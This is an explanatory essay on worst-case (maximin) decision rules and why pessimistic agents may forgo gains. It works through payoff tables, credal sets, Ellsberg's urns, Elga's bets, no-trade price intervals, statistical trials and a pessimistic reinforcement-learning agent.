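# Why a worst-case agent may decline to act, and how to change its rule: the missed-wins problem

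## What a worst-case agent is and how it chooses

A worst-case agent, or pessimistic agent, is a decision-maker that judges every action by its worst possible result. It finds each action's lowest payoff across all the circumstances it considers possible, then picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Decision theorists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff. The rule entered statistics in the 1940s and spread from there to economics, engineering and, more recently, the design of cautious artificial agents.

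A well-known drawback of this rule is that an agent that considers only the worst result can turn down a large and likely gain for fear of a small and unlikely loss. In some settings it does nothing at all. One could call this the problem of missed wins, or of forgone gains. A forgone gain is what the agent would have gained in the actual world by taking a better available action.

### Floors and the maximin formula

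An action is anything the agent can choose. The null action is to do nothing, for example by waiting or refusing an offer. A world is a complete account of what would follow from each action. It may specify one payoff for each action, which is the simplest case, or only the probabilities of various payoffs. One world is actual, and the agent has to choose before it finds out which. The consistent worlds are those that the agent's evidence has not ruled out. A plain worst-case agent considers all the consistent worlds.

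Write u(a, w) for the payoff of action a in world w, A for the set of available actions and W for the set of worlds the agent considers. The floor of an action is its lowest payoff over W, and maximin picks the action with the highest floor:

$$\text{floor}(a)=\min_{w\in W}u(a,w),\qquad a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \text{floor}(a)$$

This formula contains no probabilities. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, treats their absence as a defining feature of the rule. The agent knows only that the actual world belongs to W, and has no information about which members are likelier. He uses the older term "security level" for the floor, since an agent that picks an action can count on at least that much. He also shows how to include a hard prohibition by assigning an action a payoff of minus infinity in any world where it would break the prohibition. One such world is enough to rule out the action,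 however well it does in the others.

Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent can build something new at full scale (Build), try it on a small scale (Trial), or leave things as they are (Wait, the null action). It considers three worlds.

| Action | Good | Mixed | Bad | Floor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trial | 30 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 25.4 |
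| Build | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

The floors are 10, 8 and 0, so the maximin agent waits. The last column needs probabilities, and uses 0.60 for Good, 0.35 for Mixed and 0.05 for Bad. Build, for instance, comes to 0.60 × 100 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 81. An agent that maximises expected payoff therefore builds, and it ranks the three actions in exactly the reverse order. (A fourth world, Doom, pays 0 whatever the agent does. It counts among the considered worlds only where a calculation names it.)

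The maximin agent uses little of the table. It would still wait if the payoff of Build in Good rose from 100 to a million, or if the probability of Bad fell from one in twenty to one in a billion, as long as Bad stayed in W.

### Expected payoffs over a set of probabilities

Most agents know something about the odds without knowing them exactly. A credal set represents this partial knowledge with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee, with each distribution representing one member's opinions. When an agent can't assign a single probability, its uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Many authors call this "ambiguity" and keep "risk" for cases with known odds, such as a fair coin.

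Maximin carries over easily. For each action, compute the expected payoff under every distribution p in the credal set C, take the lowest, and choose the action for which that lowest figure is highest:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \min_{p\in C}\ \sum_{w} p(w)\,u(a,w)$$

Each distribution can count as a world with probabilities attached, so an action's "floor" is still its lowest expected payoff over everything the agent considers.

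If C contains a single distribution, this is ordinary maximisation of expected payoff. If C contains every distribution over Good, Mixed and Bad, the rule reduces to the first formula, because for each action some distribution puts all its weight on the world that is worst for that action. Between these extremes, the choice can depend on how wide C is. Suppose the agent is sure that Good and Mixed stand in the ratio 60 to 35, but knows only that the probability of Bad is between 0.05 and 0.50. The worst distribution for Build has Bad at 0.50, where Build still has an expected payoff of 42.6, against 17.2 for Trial and 10 for Wait, so the agent builds. If C is widened to let the probability of Bad go up to 0.95, with the payoffs and the rule unchanged, the lowest expected payoff drops to 4.3 for Build and 8.9 for Trial, so the agent waits.

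On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent updates its credal set by discarding the distributions that gave the evidence a probability of zero and conditioning each of the others on the evidence. A distribution that gave the evidence a very low probability stays in the set. Some agents hold a prior over several credal sets and assume the worst only within each, as Vanessa Kosoy explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP.

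### Wald's statistician against Nature

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, outlined the theory behind the rule in 1939 and connected it with the theory of games in 1945. Wald (1950) gave the full treatment in *Statistical Decision Functions*. In one of his examples, a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample, without knowing what share of the lot is defective. For each possible share, a decision procedure has a risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the inspection. Wald's minimax solution is the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. A loss is a payoff with the sign reversed, so minimising the maximum loss is the same as maximising the minimum payoff.

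His case for the rule was modest, and he did not claim that rational agents must be pessimists. He wrote that a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when no prior distribution over the possible truths exists, or when the experimenter does not know it. He also described a game in which the experimenter picks a procedure and Nature picks the truth, and neither knows the other's choice. He granted that one can hardly say Nature wants to do harm, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to behave as if it did. He added that the mathematics would be useful even to readers who rejected that attitude.

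Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution also minimises expected loss under some particular prior, which he calls least favorable. In the running example, an agent that maximises expected payoff would wait only if it put the probability of Bad at about 0.89 or higher, with Good and Mixed still in the ratio 60 to 35. The maximin agent acts as if it held that belief, although the actual probability is 0.05.

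### Ellsberg's urns and the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler

Wald's argument starts from missing information, while a second argument starts from preferences that many people seem to have. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each, and subjects are told nothing about the mix in urn B. A subject bets on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and wins 100 dollars if right. Many subjects do not care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

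No single probability fits these choices. Preferring "black from A" to "black from B" means giving black from B a probability below one half. Preferring "red from A" to "red from B" means the same for red. The two probabilities for urn B then add up to less than one, but they must add up to exactly one because every ball is either red or black.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) adopt the explanation that the subject has too little information about urn B to form one prior, so considers a set of them and values each bet by its lowest expected utility. (The paper appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* in 1989, the date most people cite.) If the set allows every mix, a bet on black or red from urn B is worth zero, because the urn might hold no balls of that colour. A bet on urn A is worth an even chance of 100 dollars under every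 prior. If the set allows only mixes with 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on urn B is worth a 40 per cent chance of 100 dollars, which is still worse than a bet on urn A.

How strongly the urn choices support a worst-case rule is open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the preferences a robust feature of many subjects' answers, but cites experiments in which they were less common than usually supposed. It also reports a rival explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who suggest that subjects carry over a habit from ordinary life, where anyone who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. On that reading, subjects have ordinary single probabilities but distrust the person holding the urn. That would explain the choices without making pessimism rational when nobody is on the other side of the bet.

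Gilboa and Schmeidler's main contribution is a theorem about an agent's preferences over acts, where an act is an action whose result depends on which world is actual. The theorem assumes that these preferences meet five conditions. Three are common in decision theory: the agent can rank all acts consistently, its ranking has no sudden jumps, and if one act is at least as good as another in every world, the agent likes it at least as much. The other two need more explanation.

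A standard axiom requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a coin flip between f and a third act h to a coin flip between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker version, certainty-independence, requires this only when h gives the same result in every world, because an uncertain h can work as a hedge. For example, the subject is indifferent between "black from B" and "red from B". Mixing each half and half with "red from B" leaves the second unchanged but turns the first into an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The subject may well prefer that even chance, which certainty-independence allows although the standard axiom forbids it.

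Uncertainty aversion means the agent welcomes hedges. If it is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of distributions for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher minimum expected utility across the set. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to a set never changes an act's minimum expected utility, because averaging distributions only averages the expected utilities. If the agent also prefers at least one act to another, only one such set fits its preferences.

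The theorem shows that maximin over a credal set is a coherent way to choose, and it makes clear where this rule differs from expected utility. It does not specify which distributions an agent's designer should put in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler recover the set from preferences the agent already has, whereas a designer has to choose the set first and accept the preferences that result. As the two ranges for Bad showed, the choice of set can determine whether the agent ever acts.

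### What the rule buys and what it costs

Worst-case choice is attractive because it guarantees the agent at least the floor of its action in whichever considered world is the actual one, or at least that much in expectation if the worlds come with probabilities. The agent needs only a list of candidate worlds for this, not an exact prior. The guarantee doesn't hold if the actual world is missing from the list, so a cautious designer has a reason to make the list long.

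Caution is most useful where the agent cannot undo a mistake. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover lost value, and an agent cannot safely learn where the traps are by trial and error. If an action leads to a bad enough trap in even one of the worlds the agent considers, the action's worst-case value is low and the worst-case agent avoids it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, want an artificial agent to have something close to this property. They work with a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards how to behave, because designers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment in advance. Their agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, and a single number sets the size of that set. Given an assumption about which models the agent can consider, they prove that a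 sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing "unprecedented events" with a probability as close to one as the designers like, even if the designers cannot say what those events are. They acknowledge that pessimism also discourages exploration.

Sniedovich describes the payoff that a worst-case agent gives up as an insurance premium, and one of his tables shows how large it can be. The table lists the payoffs of four options in ten scenarios. One option has a payoff of 3 in every scenario. The other three have payoffs between 0 and 900 that average about 450, and each falls below 3 in exactly one scenario, a different one for each option. Maximin picks the option with the constant payoff of 3. The scenarios are not assumed to be equally likely, so the average of 450 is not an expected payoff. Still, an agent would have to assign very unusual probabilities to the scenarios to prefer the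 3.

A worst-case agent does nothing only when inaction has the best worst-case outcome. In another of Sniedovich's examples, inaction has the worst one. A decision-maker chooses how well to protect a public facility against natural disasters. No protection costs nothing up front but leads to 16 million dollars of damage in the worst scenario. Full protection costs 12 million and prevents all damage. A decision-maker following the worst-case rule buys full protection, even though every cheaper option, including no protection, would cost less in total in four scenarios out of five.

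In the running example, the agent gives up 90 in Good and 50 in Mixed by waiting, and avoids losing 10 in Bad. (Some rival rules use regret, which is calculated the same way, as the best payoff available in a world minus the payoff received there.) At the stated probabilities, waiting lowers the agent's expected payoff by 71 to avoid a loss of 10 that has a one in twenty chance of happening.

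## How to check whether a worst-case rule will choose inaction

A designer can find out whether a maximin agent will do nothing before ever running it. The check needs the table of payoffs and no probabilities:

1. Find the floor of the null action.
2. For every other action, look for a considered world in which it pays that amount or less.

If every other action yields less than the null action's floor in at least one considered world, the agent must choose the null action. If some action yields more than that floor in every considered world, the agent will act. Otherwise, at least one other action never yields less than the floor, but none yields more in every considered world. The null action then ties for the best worst case, so maximin permits inaction without requiring it.

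In the running example, Bad alone puts both Trial and Build below Wait's worst-case value of 10, but it could take two worlds to rule them out. If Build yielded 0 in Mixed and 60 in Bad, the agent would still wait, because Bad would rule out Trial and Mixed would rule out Build. Evidence against Bad would then make only Trial acceptable.

The test compares an action's floor with the null action's floor, and the two may occur in different worlds. Suppose Wait were worth only 4 in Mixed because a competitor acted first. Its floor would drop to 4 and the agent would choose Trial, although Trial still does worse than Wait in Bad. If an action beats the null action in every world, it has the higher floor, so maximin does not require inaction.

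The designer can also use the gap between the floors to see what would have to change. Trial falls short by 2, so the agent would choose it if its loss in Bad shrank by more than 2.

If the agent has a credal set, the designer compares each action's lowest expected payoff instead. Expected payoff changes linearly with the probabilities, so the designer only needs to check the extreme distributions in the set. Suppose again that the probabilities of Good and Mixed are in the ratio 60 to 35, and that the agent knows only an upper and a lower limit for the probability of Bad. Only the upper limit affects the choice. The agent builds if that limit is below about 0.88, chooses Trial if it is between about 0.88 and 0.89, and waits if it is higher.

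### Ties, and what leximin does about them

Now add Doom, the world that pays 0 whatever the agent does.

| Action | Floor without Doom | Floor with Doom | Payoffs with Doom, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0, 10, 10, 10 |
| Trial | 8 | 0 | 0, 8, 20, 30 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 60, 100 |

All three floors are 0, so maximin no longer distinguishes between the actions, and the tie-break decides which one the agent takes. This is true even if the program's author never thought about ties. A routine that returns the first maximum it finds will return Wait if Wait comes first in the list. An observer would see the same idle agent as before and might blame the worst-case rule, even though that rule equally allows Build.

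The repair depends on whether the inaction comes from a tie. If it does, a designer can end it by changing the tie-break. If the null action's floor is strictly the highest, the tie-break is never used, and the designer has to change the payoffs, the considered worlds or the rule.

An obvious tie-break is to pick the tied action with the highest expected payoff, which is Build in the running example. The result is odd because adding Doom, a world in which the agent's choice makes no difference, moves the agent from waiting to Build, the boldest action available.

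Leximin avoids this jump. It compares the actions' worst payoffs, then their second-worst payoffs if the worst are equal, and so on. With Doom included, the second-worst payoffs are 10, 8 and 0, so the agent waits, as it did before. Adding a world where every action has the same payoff never changes a leximin choice.

So leximin breaks the tie here and again requires the agent to wait. When the worst payoffs are tied, it makes the agent act only if acting does better at the next-lowest payoff where the two options differ. If Trial's payoff in Bad were 12 instead of 8, its payoffs would be 0, 12, 20 and 30, and leximin would choose it over Wait. Plain maximin would still permit waiting, even though Trial would be at least as good in every world and better in three.

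One weakness of leximin is that its ranking can depend on how the designer counts worlds. Suppose one action pays 0 in rain and 9 in sunshine, and another pays 8 in rain and 0 in sunshine. Leximin ranks the first higher, because the worst payoffs tie at 0 and the next-worst payoff is 9 rather than 8. If the designer splits rain into light rain and heavy rain with the same payoffs, the payoffs from worst to best become 0, 0, 9 for the first action and 0, 8, 8 for the second, and leximin ranks the second higher. Splitting a world this way doesn't change maximin's ranking, because each action's worst payoff stays the same.

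Doom also does less damage to an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose every distribution in the credal set gives Doom a probability of at most one half, and the agent's opinions about the other worlds do not depend on Doom's probability. Then Doom cuts every action's lowest expected payoff by at most half and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. All the actions tie only if some distribution makes Doom certain.

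### What odds a worst-case agent will accept

Refusing a bet pays exactly 0 in every world, so the floor test turns into a formula. Suppose the agent stakes 1 and gains b if it wins, and let p be the lowest probability of winning under any distribution in its credal set. Accepting has a floor of pb − (1 − p). For any p above zero, the agent accepts only if

$$p\,b-(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b>\frac{1-p}{p}$$

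If p = 0.4, as in a bet on Ellsberg's urn B when it holds between 40 and 60 black balls, b must be more than 1.5 for the agent to accept. If p = 0.01, b must be more than 99. If p = 0, the floor of accepting is −1 however large b is, so the agent declines at any odds. The formula leaves out the highest probability of winning, so an agent that puts its chances between 1 and 2 per cent needs the same odds as one that puts them between 1 and 99 per cent.

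If the bet is certain to lose in even one world the agent considers, p is zero, and the agent will refuse permanently if evidence cannot rule out that world. Nate Soares, who argues against maximin in general, gives the example of a tennis match. One player is far better than the other, but the agent does not know which. The match is already over, so the agent thinks its probability for "Anabel won" ought to be either 0 or 1. A bookmaker now offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the agent chooses. The worst distribution for a bet on Anabel is the one in which she certainly lost, and the worst for a bet on her opponent is the one in which Anabel certainly won, so the agent refuses both bets. An agent that gave each player an even chance would value a stake of 1 at about half a billion.

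Part of the problem is how the agent chose its credal set. Before the match it might have put Anabel's chances of winning between 0.01 and 0.99, and would then have accepted any odds above 99 to one. It has learned nothing since about who is the better player. Every past event either happened or did not, so an agent that represents "the answer is yes or no and I don't know which" by a credal set containing both certainties will refuse every bet about the past. A defender of maximin can plausibly reply that the set should contain the opinions that the evidence supports, and that this evidence never supported certainty. The designer must then keep certainties out of the set, because maximin has no check for them.

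The agent also has a way to bet under maximin if it may toss a coin. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) credits Howard Raiffa with the point that a coin toss can choose the colour in a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow an agent to prefer this kind of hedge.

The same trick works for the tennis match. If a coin flip picks the player, the agent has an even chance of winning the bet no matter who wins the match. The floor of the whole plan is then (b − 1)/2, so any odds better than even are acceptable. But the agent has to go through with the bet after the coin lands. By then the bet is on a named player and has a floor of −1, while refusing still pays 0, so an agent that reconsiders will back out.

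### Elga's two bets

A pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) raises the same question about separate choices and whole plans. An agent is unsure about some proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that someone will offer it A and, immediately afterwards, B. It cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and will learn nothing about H between the offers.

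Elga lets the probability of H lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false, so its expected payoff is lowest when H has probability 0.8, where it is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −5. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false, so its expected payoff is lowest when H has probability 0.1, where it is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.5. A maximin agent that considers either bet in isolation therefore refuses it, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5, since one always wins 15 while the other loses 10.

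| Policy | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Accept B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single probability for H never refuses both bets. It accepts A if it thinks H is less than 60 per cent likely and B if it thinks H is more than 40 per cent likely, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Elga's central premise is that a perfectly rational agent would also accept at least one bet, since refusing both leaves it 5 dollars worse off than accepting both, whether or not H is true. He offers no further argument for the premise and asks readers to imagine an agent that refuses both. He then argues that there is no acceptable rule for choosing with a range of probabilities, and concludes that perfect rationality requires exact ones.

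In 2010 Elga counted maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew that claim in Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, where he credits Teddy Seidenfeld for pressing closely related points and notes that Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found the mistake independently. The claim was wrong because, as the table shows, "accept both" has the highest worst-case payoff if the agent chooses one policy for both bets.

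The agent does not need to commit in advance to accepting both bets if it expects to follow maximin again at the second bet and reasons backwards. If it has accepted A, accepting B as well guarantees 5, while refusing B leaves it with A alone, which has a floor of −5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, B alone has a floor of −7.5, so it will refuse B. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing A leads to 0, so the agent accepts A and then B.

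This answers the objection to maximin only for an agent that counts the bets it already holds and knows which bets it will be offered. An agent that is unsure whether B will follow A may still refuse both. Suppose B will follow with a probability of at least r, whether or not H is true. The agent's lowest expected payoff from accepting A is then 5r − 5(1 − r), which is above 0 only if r is more than one half. If the agent considers a world in which B never comes, it refuses A, and then refuses B if B is offered after all.

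Foresight doesn't help in another version, where a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered A or B and there is no second offer. A policy of accepting whichever bet comes has an expected payoff of 2.5 whether or not H is true, so a maximin agent that chooses its policy before the toss accepts. An agent that chooses after the toss refuses, because it then faces one particular bet whose worst case is a loss. Before the toss, that agent would pay up to 2.5 to sign a contract binding it to accept the bet without seeing the coin. Elga notes in his correction that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay like this to avoid relevant information.

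Elga objects to the suggestion that the agent can simply make a plan and stick to it. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money, in two situations. In one, she has refused A and is now offered B. In the other, she is offered only B. Accepting B would have the same consequences in both situations, and so would refusing it, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one and permit her to refuse it in the other. A plan she made earlier changes nothing she cares about. Elga acknowledges that some philosophers disagree, and hold that a rational agent keeps to its plans in certain circumstances because agents who do so fare better.

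The objection applies to the agent that lets a coin choose its bet. After the toss, that agent is in exactly the same position as someone who was offered that bet outright, and its only reason to accept is its earlier plan. An agent that accepts A and then B avoids the objection because holding A changes what it gets by accepting B.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's conclusion more broadly. They argue that his assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose sensibly over time. For a designer, the narrower lesson is that predicting what a maximin agent will do requires knowing whether it evaluates single actions or complete policies and whether it can bind its future choices, as well as its credal set and the payoffs.

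### Prices at which nobody trades

Economists found the same inaction in financial markets. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) considered an investor who divides money between a safe asset and an uncertain one. The investor can buy the uncertain asset or sell it short, which means selling it now and owing its value later. An investor who uses a single probability distribution does neither at exactly one price, but Dow and Werlang showed that an investor averse to ambiguity does neither over a range of prices.

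*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) restates the result and proves it under weaker conditions. An investor who starts with certain wealth buys if the price is below the asset's lowest expected value and sells short if it is above the highest. At prices in between, the investor does not trade, because buying and selling short would each lose money in expectation under some distribution the investor considers.

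*Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets* (Mukerji and Tallon, 2001) gives a numerical example. An asset will be worth 1 in a low state or 3 in a high state. The investor knows only that the low state has a probability of at least 0.3 and the high state a probability of at least 0.4. The probability of the high state is therefore between 0.4 and 0.7, and the asset's expected value is between 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4. At a price of 2.1, a buyer's lowest expected gain is 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3 and a short seller's is 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3. Doing nothing yields 0, so a worst-case investor does nothing. An investor who put the probability of the high state at exactly 0.55 would value the asset at 2.1, and would buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one.

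Elga's bets have the same structure. Accepting B is like paying 10 dollars for a ticket that pays 25 if H is true, and accepting A is like selling that ticket for 15. If the probability of H is between 0.1 and 0.8, the ticket's expected value is between 2.5 and 20. Both prices fall inside this no-trade range, so an agent that considers the trades one at a time declines both and misses the chance to buy at 10 and sell at 15.

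When an agent can combine its actions, finding a separate bad world for each one isn't enough. The 2016 paper *Who would invest only in the risk-free asset?* studies a general class of investors who maximise their lowest expected utility and can trade over time. It proves that such an investor holds only the safe asset exactly when a single distribution among those considered makes every available trading strategy a supermartingale, meaning that its expected future value is never higher than its present value. At a price of 2.1, the distribution that gives the high state a probability of 0.55 does this, because neither buying nor selling has an expected gain. No distribution does this for Elga's bets, because A has no expected gain only if H has a probability of at least 0.6, and B has none only if H has a probability of at most 0.4.

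The investor's starting position also matters. Mukerji and Tallon point out that doing nothing has a special advantage in Dow and Werlang's setting because ambiguity does not affect its value. That advantage can disappear if the investor already bears a risk. Suppose an investor has an income of 3 in the low state and 1 in the high state, the reverse of the asset's payoffs. Without trading, the lowest expected income is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Buying one unit of the asset at 2.1 leaves 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 in either state, so this investor buys, even though the beliefs, price and rule are the same as before. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) finds that inertia also vanishes when investors have a risk they cannot hedge, because their outcome is then uncertain whatever they do. A designer computing the null action's floor therefore has to include everything the agent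 already holds or stands to lose.

An agent could still decline to act after this change if it followed a rule proposed by Truman Bewley, which Mukerji and Tallon contrast with maximin. Under Bewley's rule, an agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better. If "better" means a higher expected payoff under every distribution the agent considers, the investor with the risky income would not buy at 2.1, because the purchase has an expected loss of 0.3 when the high state has a probability of 0.4. One way to find out which rule an idle agent follows is to give it a risky starting position. A maximin agent moves towards the option with the best worst case, while a Bewley agent tends to stay where it started.

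An agent may still decline to trade even when the trade would offset a risk it already bears. Mukerji and Tallon describe a shop owner in Detroit whose income depends on the car industry. The owner could insure against a slump by selling car makers' shares short, but each share also carries risks peculiar to its firm, which the owner bears only by trading. If those risks are ambiguous enough, the lowest price that a short seller will take can exceed the highest that a buyer will pay, because the seller assumes that the firm will do well and the buyer assumes that it will do badly. Spreading the trade over many firms doesn't solve the problem, because the two sides still fear different average results.

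An investor who gives instructions before knowing the price also behaves differently. Greinecker and Kuzmics study limit orders, which state in advance how much to buy or sell at each possible price. Suppose the asset is again worth 1 or 3, and its price is equally likely to be 2.0 or 2.2 and gives no clue to its value. An investor who sees the price first stays out at either price, since both lie between 1.8 and 2.4. But an order to buy one unit at 2.0 and sell one short at 2.2 has an expected gain of 0.1 whether the asset is worth 1 or 3. If it is worth 1, the purchase loses 1.0 and the sale gains 1.2, each with a chance of one half. If it is worth 3, the purchase gains 1.0 and the sale loses 0.8, with the same chances.

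Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version that allows for informative prices and risk-averse investors. Any limit order that an ambiguity-averse investor would choose could also be the choice of an expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk. For investors with a credal set, the single belief that explains the order can come from that set or from averages of its members, so the result doesn't rely on extreme opinions. They also note that Dow and Werlang's investor can be read as applying maximin only after seeing the price. That investor still refuses to trade at 2.0 and at 2.2, and forgoes an expected gain of 0.1 that was available under every distribution before the price appeared.

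## When more evidence does not end the inaction

Evidence against Bad should lead an agent that waits for fear of Bad to stop waiting, but this can fail in three ways. The agent may choose a policy that ignores the evidence. Bad may be consistent with everything observed so far. Or the agent may get no evidence about acting, because it never acts.

### Trials that cannot change the choice

Suppose an agent must choose between a status quo that succeeds half the time and a new option that succeeds with an unknown probability q. A success pays 1 and a failure pays 0, so the status quo has an expected payoff of 0.5. Each value of q from 0 to 1 counts as a separate world. Before choosing, the agent sees the results of 100 free trials of the new option, and it decides in advance which results would make it switch. If s(q) is the probability that its policy leads it to switch when the true success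 rate is q, then

$$\text{expected payoff in world } q \;=\; 0.5+(q-0.5)\,s(q)$$

When q is 0.5 or lower, the second term is zero or negative, so no policy can have a floor above 0.5. Never switching has a floor of exactly 0.5. Any policy that switches after at least one possible result, such as 80 successes, has a lower floor. Every result from 0 to 100 successes is possible when q = 0.4, so s(0.4) is positive and the expected payoff there is below 0.5. The maximin agent therefore never switches, whatever the trials show.

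The loss it avoids this way is tiny. An agent that switches after more than 50 successes in 100 trials does worst when q is about 0.46. It then switches by mistake a little under one time in five and loses 0.04 each time, for an expected loss of about 0.007. If q is 0.9, the same agent almost always switches and gains 0.4. Maximin rejects even the much stricter policy of switching only after 100 successes in 100 trials, because that policy lowers the worst-case expected payoff, though by less than 10⁻³². A million trials would cut the majority policy's worst expected loss to less than 0.0001, but not to zero. If running the trials reduces the agent's payoff by any amount, it won't run them.

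Leonard Savage raised this objection in 1951, in a review of Wald's book. Lecture slides from Cemmap, a London research centre for econometrics, quote him calling the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic". He added that it can lead to the absurd conclusion that people should keep acting as if completely ignorant, however many relevant experiments they have done. According to Manski and Tetenov's *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), Savage made the point only in passing. Charles Manski proved it in 2004 for a status quo with a known average result, as in the example above.

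Manski and Tetenov also sketch the argument for the case where both options are uncertain. It holds if, in at least one world under consideration, the status quo gives its lowest payoff and the new option gives an even lower one. But if both options could fail every time in the same world, every policy has a floor of 0, so maximin permits any use of the data, including none, just as it permitted any action once the table included Doom.

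An agent that waits for the results before applying maximin also stays with the status quo. A hundred successes in a row are very improbable if q = 0.01, but they are possible at any q above 0, so they don't rule out 0.01. Unless the agent discards improbable worlds, the new option's worst case is as bad after the trials as before.

This inaction depends on treating each success rate as a separate world, which amounts to including certainty about q in the credal set. Suppose the agent knows that q is either 0.1 or 0.9, and every distribution in its credal set gives 0.9 a probability of at least 0.01. The new option's lowest expected payoff starts at 0.108. Three successes in a row raise the lowest probability of 0.9 to about 0.88 and the lowest expected payoff to about 0.80, so the agent switches. If the set also includes the distribution that makes q = 0.1 certain, no run of successes changes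 that distribution, so the lowest expected payoff stays at 0.1 and the agent never switches. As in the tennis bet, the designer has to leave such certainties out of the set.

Changing how the agent scores its policies can also help. Manski and Tetenov suggest scoring each policy by a low quantile of its payoffs across possible samples instead of the average, for example the payoff it achieves in all but the unluckiest 5 per cent of samples. In the example, a policy of switching after 59 or more successes switches mistakenly less than 5 per cent of the time at every q below 0.5, so its worst score is 0.5. That only ties with never switching, so the agent may use the data but doesn't have to.

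Savage himself suggested minimising the largest regret. Never switching has a regret of 0.5 if the new option always succeeds, whereas the majority policy's expected regret never exceeds about 0.01. Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009) derives exact minimax-regret rules for choosing between two treatments. In many cases these rules are close to picking the treatment with the better average in the trial, though they can differ considerably in small samples. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) reports the same approximation for outcomes within a bounded range, and describes maximin as intentionally ultra-conservative. So the trial data are good enough to act on, but the maximin criterion makes them useless.

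### A bad world that fits all past data

In the trial example, the evidence at least made the bad worlds less probable, but it can't do that for some bad worlds. Cohen and Hutter use such a world in the proof that their pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events.

Let μ be the true world, and let E be any event that has never happened, such as the agent opening a certain valve. Let μ_E be a second world that is identical to μ until E first happens, after which every reward is zero. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so zero forever is the worst possible future.

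Their agent starts with a prior weight for each world. After each observation it multiplies every weight by the probability which that world gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability, so the agent multiplies both weights by the same numbers. The ratio between them never changes:

$$\frac{w(\mu_E\mid\text{history})}{w(\mu\mid\text{history})}=\frac{w(\mu_E)}{w(\mu)}=c_E\qquad\text{until }E\text{ happens}$$

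Suppose μ starts with a weight of 0.1 and μ_E with 0.0001, so that c_E is one thousandth. If the agent then learns enough about the true world to become 90 per cent sure of μ, the weight of μ_E, the twin it fears, also rises ninefold, to 0.0009.

Whether the agent considers μ_E depends on β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how many worlds it considers. The agent adds worlds in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight is more than a fraction β of the total. If the weight of μ_E is greater than 1 − β, the agent must include it, because the other worlds together weigh less than β. Any action that brings about E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks a different action or, if that value is zero for every action, lets a mentor choose.

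Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world. With the weights above, 1 − β must be at most one in a million to keep this probability below 1 per cent.

The proof doesn't depend on whether E is harmful. A program only has to be able to detect E within the computing limits the designer sets for the worlds. E could be the first poisoning of a reservoir, the first green fence or the first cure for a disease. The agent avoids all such novelties alike, which is how it protects designers from disasters they can't define. Cohen and Hutter accept this, and describe the purpose of their pessimism as discouraging novelty.

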